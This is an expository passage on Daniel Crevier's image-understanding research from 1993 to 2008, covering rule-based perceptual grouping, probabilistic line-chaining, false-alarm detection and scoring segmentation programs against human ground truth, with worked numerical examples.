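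Multi-agent systems were appealing because their agents could work in different ways. In 1994 Lepage and Crevier had given a talk about a neural network that produced a sketch of an image for an expert system to analyze. A multi-agent system could include both, with a network finding the edges and rules determining what they belong to. It is difficult, however, to decide which result to accept when two agents disagree. No test results for the group's model are on record.

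Crevier defended the idea at the round table that closed the 1996 colloquium, where participants debated whether intelligence works by association, as in neural networks, or by explicit inference. He and Robert Sabourin, a colleague at ÉTS, suggested using multi-agent systems to make the two work together. Crevier also said that programmers should build in the ability to explain results if people want to keep control of the machine. Lepage's summary in Lepage and Noumeir reports this point in one sentence, and he warned that his notes were a very incomplete sample. Even so, it is the clearest statement of why Crevier cared about written-down knowledge when learning was already a serious alternative.

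### Rules about what belongs together

The group's fullest surviving account of a working system is a paper from the same colloquium by Crevier, Bouzouane, Parthasarathy Guturu and Lepage. The system used knowledge about perceptual grouping, the joining of image fragments that probably have one cause. For example, two parallel lines seldom occur by accident, so they are likely to belong to the same object. The group wanted a program to divide a picture of a cup into body, opening and handle, as a person would, rather than find only its silhouette.

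The program picks a starting segment and looks for the shortest closed outline that contains it. It applies knowledge by adjusting the segment lengths used in this search, without changing the image. If a segment has the right relation to the starting one, the program counts it as shorter than it is, so the search is more likely to include it.

One such relation is bordering the same region. For each pair of lines, the program adds the percentages of their lengths that border a common region on the same side and subtracts the percentages for opposite sides. If a region runs along the whole right side of line A and 80 percent of the right side of line B, the pair scores 180 points before a final scaling. If the region has also leaked through a gap and touches 1 percent of B's left side, the formula subtracts A's 100 and B's 1, leaving 79. The group knew that such leaks were usually impossible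 to eliminate and designed the subtraction to deal with them, but the penalty in this example is far too large for so small a leak.

The other main relation is parallelism. The program calculates a penalty *P* that grows with the angle between two segments, their sideways distance, their lengthwise offset and the difference in their lengths. It then squeezes *P* into the range from 0 to 1:

p = (2/π) × arctan(*P*)

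A perfect pair gets p = 0, and *P* = 1 gives p = 0.5. The paper proposes multiplying the segment's length by 1 − p, which is backwards, because a segment in a perfect pair would keep its full length while one in a very poor pair would shrink almost to nothing and join the outline with almost no penalty. The group presumably meant to reduce the length *by* the fraction 1 − p, since they wrote elsewhere in the paper that related segments should get a factor smaller than one.

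To choose each starting segment, the program sorted the segments by length, began with the longest, and then took the next longest that wasn't yet part of an outline. Although the system was described as knowledge-based, an ordinary loop could do this step without any rules.

The group tested the program on one black-and-white photograph of their laboratory, 256 pixels square, which yielded 204 edge segments and 120 regions. They showed three of the resulting outlines. One came from a computer monitor, a sensible hard case because the screen and casing form nested rectangles, and methods that only follow edges tend to jump between them. But all three outlines were rectangular, and the group reported no accuracy score or comparison with another program, so the test shows only that the method could work. They left object recognition, the step that would have made this image understanding, for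 later.

### The objection to flat rule bases

In *Interpreting Line Drawing Images*, Pridmore, Darwish and Elliman (2002) objected to how the field of image understanding organized its knowledge. Early expert systems were large collections of supposedly independent rules with a single reasoning program to apply them. Their builders promised that the systems would be easy to extend and could explain their reasoning, but the systems proved very hard to develop, maintain and understand. Other builders of expert systems had moved on, they wrote, but people in image understanding "continue to rely upon 1st generation techniques". They cited Crevier and Lepage's 1997 survey as an example because it took rules plus a reasoning program as its basic architecture.

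They proposed starting with the type of task instead. Diagnosing a disease and labelling a line on a map are both classification tasks. In each, the program simplifies the data, matches it to a general category, then narrows the category down. A designer who knows these steps can say which one each piece of knowledge serves, and can trace a failure to that step.

The criticism of flat rule bases is fair. In the scratch example, a rule that discards parallel lines might run before the rule that joins broken scratches, and a reader couldn't see the conflict by looking at either rule. The criticism is less fair to the survey as a whole, because Crevier and Lepage were reviewing a literature in which such systems were the norm, and their seven modules were an attempt to organize it. Still, the modules sort knowledge by subject, and Pridmore and colleagues wanted it sorted by its role in the reasoning.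 A program divided into the seven modules could still be impossible to follow when it runs.

The critics had not shown that their approach produced better vision programs either. They analyzed existing systems on paper and called this a first step. They did find that two rule-based programs, one for sea charts and one for maps, had very similar underlying structures, so a flat rule base could hide a sound design. Other researchers addressed a related weakness, that systems mixing knowledge of the subject with their procedures were tied to a single application. *Image Understanding and Scene Models* proposed storing this knowledge in ontologies, formal descriptions of concepts and their relations.

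### What replaced hand-written knowledge

Even with better organization, someone would still have had to write the knowledge down, which was the main difficulty. In 2012 a neural network trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs won the ImageNet recognition contest by a wide margin, and most vision researchers soon switched to machine learning. In *From Knowledge based Vision Systems to Cognitive Vision Systems* (2018), de Souza Alves, Silva de Oliveira and colleagues still saw a role for explicit knowledge. They found that it had improved accuracy and reduced the need for data in a range of applications, and they complained that learned systems performed poorly on anything unlike their training images.

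Larger models have since weakened that complaint. Meta's SAM 3, released in November 2025, takes a short phrase naming a kind of object and outlines every example of it in an image or video. Its developers trained it on data with about four million different labels, without writing rules for what each thing looks like. A factory still has to decide that 2 millimetres is too long for a scratch, so people still supply the task-domain knowledge in Crevier and Lepage's scheme, while most of the rest now comes from training.

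In exchange, engineers gave up the kind of explanation Crevier asked for in 1996. A rule-based inspection program can list the rules that led it to reject a part. A neural network calculates its result from hundreds of millions of learned numbers, and an engineer can't find out why the part failed by reading them.

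## Finding lines and regions in images: algorithms from 1993 to 2008

Crevier's grouping program of 1996 started from edge segments and regions that other algorithms had extracted from the photograph. He also worked on this extraction step from 1993 until 2008, well after his last known publication from ÉTS. The later papers rely less on settings that an engineer picks by eye. In 1999 he judged lines by how likely they were to occur by chance, and in 2008 he judged regions by how well they matched what people draw.

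### Hue, arcs and resistors

According to ÉTS, Crevier presented two papers on hue at conferences in Boston and Vancouver in September 1993, one about segmenting colour images by hue and the other about computing the statistics of hue distributions. Hue is a colour's position on the colour wheel, measured as an angle, with red at 0 degrees, green at 120 and blue at 240. It is useful because shadows change it very little. A red wall might measure 200, 40 and 40 in red, green and blue under full light, and 100, 20 and 20 in shade. Its brightness has halved, but its hue is 0 degrees in both, so a program that segments by hue won't split the wall in two.

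Hue statistics are awkward because hue is an angle on a colour wheel. Two reds at 350 and 10 degrees have an ordinary average of 180, which is cyan. To average hues correctly, a program has to treat each one as an arrow and add the arrows. Hue is also unreliable for greys. A pixel with red, green and blue values of 101, 100, 100 counts as red and one with values of 100, 100, 101 counts as blue, though they look the same. This limits the use of hue in industrial inspection, where many parts are bare metal.

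At a 1994 conference, Crevier and Yoo presented a method for extracting straight lines and circular arcs from images. Arcs matter in factories because holes, wheels and bottle necks are round. A program that can fit only straight lines needs about 16 of them to follow a circle of radius 50 pixels to within one pixel, while a circle takes three numbers, two for the centre and one for the radius. At the same conference, Crevier, Yoo, Lepage and Harley Myler presented a paper on turning grey-level images into line drawings.

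Crevier presented a resistive network model for segmentation and perceptual grouping at MIT in January 1996 and published it that November. In a typical resistive network for images, each pixel is a junction connected to its neighbours by resistors, whose resistance is low where neighbouring pixels look alike and high where they differ. Each junction receives a voltage that matches its pixel's brightness, and current flows until the voltages settle. Noise evens out inside a region, but a step in brightness survives at the border because little current crosses it. Such a network needs no rule about which pixels to join first, but current leaks through any gap in a border, much as regions leaked in the grouping program Crevier presented in May 1996.

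### Rejoining broken lines

In *A Probabilistic Method for Extracting Chains of Collinear Segments*, Crevier (1999) addressed the problem of rejoining the pieces of a broken line. A program that fits edge segments to a photograph may return the straight edge of a desk as several pieces, because a cup hides part of it and glare washes out another part.

His method first selects pairs of edge segments that could plausibly belong to one line. For each pair, it computes the chance that two random lines would align at least as well, and keeps the pairs for which this chance is small. It then links pairs that share a segment into chains and tests each chain as a whole. Finally, it repeats the process, treating the chains as longer segments, to bridge larger gaps.

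A probability puts sideways distance and angle on the same scale. This was an improvement on the parallelism penalty of the 1996 program, for which an engineer had to decide how many pixels of sideways distance were as bad as one degree of angle.

A simplified example shows why direction alone isn't enough. If line directions were random, the direction of one segment would fall within 5 degrees on either side of another's with probability 10/180, or about 0.056. The 204 segments in the 1996 laboratory photograph form 20,706 pairs, so about 1,150 of them would match by accident.

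A test of position could also require the near end of the second segment to fall in a narrow box extending from either end of the first. Each box would be 4 pixels wide and as long as the largest gap allowed. For a gap of 10 pixels, the two boxes would cover 80 of the 65,536 pixels in that photograph.

| What a pair must satisfy | Chance for one random pair | Accidental matches among 20,706 pairs |
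| --- | --- | --- |
| Directions within 5 degrees | 0.056 | 1,150 |
| The same, with a gap of at most 10 pixels | 0.000068 | 1.4 |
| The same, with a gap of at most 40 pixels | 0.00027 | 5.6 |
| Directions within 1 degree, gap of at most 40 pixels | 0.000054 | 1.1 |

The last two rows suggest why it helps to work in several passes. Allowing a longer gap produces more accidental matches unless the directions have to agree more closely, and the directions of short segments are poorly known. An error of one pixel at each end can turn a 10-pixel segment by about 11 degrees, but a 100-pixel segment by only about 1 degree. Joining nearby pieces first makes longer segments, so the program has more accurate directions when it compares distant ones.

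### Why the chances don't multiply

A chain of four segments has three junctions. Suppose that at each junction, an alignment as good as the one observed has a 0.1 chance of arising by accident. Multiplying the three chances gives 0.001, which understates the chance of so good a chain arising by accident, even if the junctions are independent. Many other combinations, such as 0.01, 0.2 and 0.5, give the same product or a smaller one and would have looked at least as convincing. Together, they bring the chance to about 0.032, which is 32 times higher. The error grows with the length of the chain, so a program that multiplied would accept long chains of mediocre junctions.

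Junctions aren't fully independent either. Each middle segment belongs to two of them, so an error in its measured direction affects both.

The time needed to account for all this exactly grows exponentially with the number of junctions. Crevier found a simplification whose running time grows only linearly. If each extra junction doubled the work, a chain with 20 junctions would take about a million steps, whereas under a linear rule it would take 20 times as long as a single junction. Without some such reduction, the test would be unusable on long chains, which are the ones most worth finding.

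The weak point is the assumption that lines are randomly oriented, because indoor scenes and streets are full of vertical and horizontal edges. If half the segments in a picture are vertical and the other half random, two segments agree to within 5 degrees about 29 percent of the time, five times as often as the simple calculation predicts. A program built on that calculation will produce confidence estimates that are too high in the scenes where straight lines are most common.

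### Counting false alarms instead

A year later, the French mathematicians Desolneux, Moisan and Morel published a different solution in *Meaningful Alignments* (2000). They started from the same idea as Crevier, that a structure is worth reporting if it would rarely occur by chance. They traced this idea to the vision researcher David Lowe, who in 1985 had calculated the chance that two lines are parallel to within 5 degrees. Lowe put it at 5/180, or 1 in 36, which counts deviations to one side only. They objected that a low probability for one pair means little until you know how many pairs there are. Among thousands of pairs, an event with a 1 in 36 chance will happen many times.

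So they calculated the number of accidents to expect in the whole image, which they called the number of false alarms. Their method doesn't use fitted edge segments. It assigns a direction to each pixel from the brightness around it, then goes along each candidate line and counts how many pixels have a direction that agrees with the line's. If *k* of the *l* pixels tested agree, then in an image *N* pixels on a side

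number of false alarms = *N*⁴ × (chance that at least *k* of *l* random pixels agree)

Here *N*⁴ is approximately the number of possible segments between pairs of pixels, or about 69 billion for an image 512 pixels on a side. With a precision of 1/16, the chance that nine random pixels all agree is 1 in 16⁹, also about 1 in 69 billion. A run of nine agreeing pixels should therefore occur by accident about once per image. A run of eight should occur about 16 times per image, and a run of twelve about once in 4,000 images. The user sets only the number of accidental runs to tolerate.

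Using the expected number of false alarms also avoids much of the difficulty with dependent events. Candidate segments overlap, so they are far from independent, and the chance of at least one false alarm is very hard to calculate. But the expected number is the sum of the separate chances, even when the events are dependent. Desolneux and colleagues still had to assume independence along a single segment, so they tested only every second pixel.

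The method found no lines in an image of pure noise or in two blurred copies of it. It found too many in a scan of pencil strokes drawn with a ruler, with a bundle of nearly parallel lines along each side of every stroke. Crevier's method probably had less trouble with this, because it began with segments that another program had already fitted, but it could not recover any line that program had missed.

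The French approach was the one that spread. In *MCMLSD*, Elder, Almazàn and colleagues (2020) describe how it became the basis of LSD, a line detector that other researchers then made much faster. *From line segments to more organized Gestalts* (2016) addressed almost the same task as Crevier, grouping short segments into long straight lines, but started from LSD's segments and used a false-alarm test.

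Elder and colleagues also avoided exponential computing time in another way. Their program first finds each full line across the image, then decides which stretches of it contain a visible edge. A line with 500 positions has 2⁵⁰⁰ possible patterns of "edge" and "no edge". They assumed that each position depends only on the one before it, so the program can find the most probable pattern exactly, in time proportional to the length of the line. They learned the probabilities from hand-labelled photographs of city scenes, which deals with the problem of unrealistic random lines, at least for cities. In their tests this method beat two neural networks on a number of measures, so methods based on explicit probabilities were still competitive for straight lines in 2020.

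### Scoring a program against several people

By the 2000s, researchers could also compare a program's regions with ground truth, reference answers made by people. The most widely used collection came from the University of California at Berkeley. Martin, Fowlkes and Malik, who worked on it, show example photographs with four to eight human segmentations each. In *Image segmentation algorithm development using ground truth image data sets* (2008), Crevier set out a way to use such collections to build better programs as well as to rank finished ones.

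Two standard measures are precision, the share of a program's boundary points that are correct, and recall, the share of the true boundary points that it finds. If a program marks 100 boundary points, of which 80 are correct, and the human reference has 120, its precision is 80/100, or 0.80, and its recall is 80/120, or 0.67. People can't trace a border to the exact pixel, so scoring programs allow a small distance between matching points. *An Empirical Study into Annotator Agreement, Ground Truth Estimation, and Algorithm Evaluation* (2013) gives the Berkeley default as 0.0075 of the image's diagonal, a little over 4 pixels for a typical Berkeley photograph.

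Most programs have a setting that controls how strong a boundary must be to be marked. Marking only the strongest boundaries raises precision and lowers recall. Plotting precision against recall for every setting gives a precision-recall curve, which shows the trade-off between them. Crevier extended these curves to measure how accurately a machine segmentation matches a reference one. This takes some care because a region is usually only partly right, covering, for example, most of a horse and a little of the grass.

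He also had to decide how to score a program when people divide the same image differently. In a photograph of a woman beside a fence, one person might outline her face, coat and hat separately but draw the fence as a single region. Another might draw every board of the fence but only one outline around the woman. A program that finds both the hat and the boards has done well, yet it matches neither drawing. Averaging its scores against the two drawings would penalize it, and so would taking the higher score.

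Crevier proposed several match measures that use multiple human segmentations and could be computed quickly. He compared them on the Berkeley images, and the results favoured a heuristic called "local best fit", which credits each part of the program's result according to the human segmentation that fits best there. The program in the example would get full credit for both the hat and the boards. But it could also get credit for a patchwork that no person would draw, and this becomes more likely as the number of human segmentations grows.

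*Evaluation of Image Segmentation Quality by Adaptive Ground Truth Composition* (Peng and Zhang, 2012) offers some indirect evidence for the idea. Peng and Zhang assembled a new reference for each result from pieces of the human ones. They guarded against patchworks by penalizing each switch between references and giving less weight to places where people disagreed. Ten observers then judged 500 pairs of segmentations. The new measure agreed with the majority on 379 pairs, compared with 333 for a standard score combining precision and recall. Both figures are inflated by 85 ties, on which any answer counted as correct; without them, the rates are 71 and 60 percent. Peng and Zhang believed they were the first to combine several references in this way. They didn't cite Crevier, whose closely related heuristic had appeared four years earlier.

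### Improving a region-merging program

Crevier tested his scoring method on statistical region merging (SRM), an algorithm Richard Nock and Frank Nielsen published in 2004. *Image Segmentation, Evaluation, and Applications* (McGuinness, 2009) explains how it works. Every pixel starts as its own region. The program lists all pairs of neighbouring pixels and sorts them by their largest difference in red, green or blue, with the most similar first. It then goes through the list once. For each pair, it merges the two regions that the pixels now belong to if the regions' average colours are close enough in all three bands.

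How close two regions' averages must be for them to merge depends on the size of the regions, since an average over a few pixels is unreliable, and on a setting, *Q*, that controls how finely the program divides the image. With *Q* at 32, on a photograph of 481 × 321 pixels, two regions of 100 pixels can merge if their averages differ by up to about 100 brightness levels out of 256. For two regions of 10,000 pixels, the limit is about 22. The method is fast because the program sorts the list only once and the differences are whole numbers from 0 to 255.

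Crevier changed it step by step and measured an increase in performance from each of four changes:

- **Colour coordinates.** SRM's use of red, green and blue makes it sensitive to shadows. The red wall from the hue example differs by 100 levels between light and shade, though its colour is the same. Coordinates that separate colour from brightness can reduce this problem. McGuinness notes that SRM loses some of its speed if the colour values aren't whole numbers.
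- **The merging rule.** Nock and Nielsen derived their rule from statistical theory. Crevier optimized it against the human segmentations instead.
- **Texture.** A black-and-white striped shirt can have the same average colour as a grey wall, so a rule that compares averages may merge them. A measure of texture tells them apart.
- **Edges.** He forced regions to stop growing at edges. A slow change in colour can otherwise carry a region across a border, one small step at a time.

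Each change added settings to adjust, and trying every combination soon becomes impractical. Six settings with ten values each would require a million runs over the whole image collection. Crevier used a search that combined deterministic steps with random (Monte Carlo) ones. In general, deterministic steps improve a good combination efficiently but can get stuck where every small change makes the results worse, and random jumps can move the search past such points.

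Later work suggests that texture and edges were a sound choice. In *A Contrario Selection of Optimal Partitions for Image Segmentation* (2013), Cardelino, Caselles and colleagues applied the false-alarm test to region merging. Their program used only colour and a simple edge detector, without training. On 200 Berkeley test images it scored 0.65 on the usual combination of precision and recall, while people scored 0.79. The best program in their comparison scored 0.73, about what the example with 80 correct points would get. Cardelino and colleagues attributed its lead partly to better features and a better boundary detector, and partly to training on Berkeley images with that same score as the goal. They listed texture and better boundary detection among the improvements they wanted to make.

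Their explanation also points to the main risk in Crevier's approach. A program tuned to a score will do well on that score, but the score may not measure what people want. McGuinness gives the extreme case of two well-known error measures that don't penalize extra detail. A program that made every pixel its own region would get a perfect result on both. Crevier sensibly compared several measures before he tuned anything, but he still fitted all his choices to one collection of photographs. A factory looking for scratches would have needed its own ground truth and a new round of tuning.

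Crevier thought his method would apply to many other segmentation algorithms. It had no obvious successors in later work on region merging and evaluation, and Cardelino and colleagues didn't cite it. By 2025 and 2026, neural networks trained on the ground truth itself had also overtaken hand-adjusted merging rules. PeerJ's *Citation sources* lists papers from 2025 on using such networks to map floods and outline jaw cysts, and one on counting cells with Meta's Segment Anything Model without first training it on those cells.
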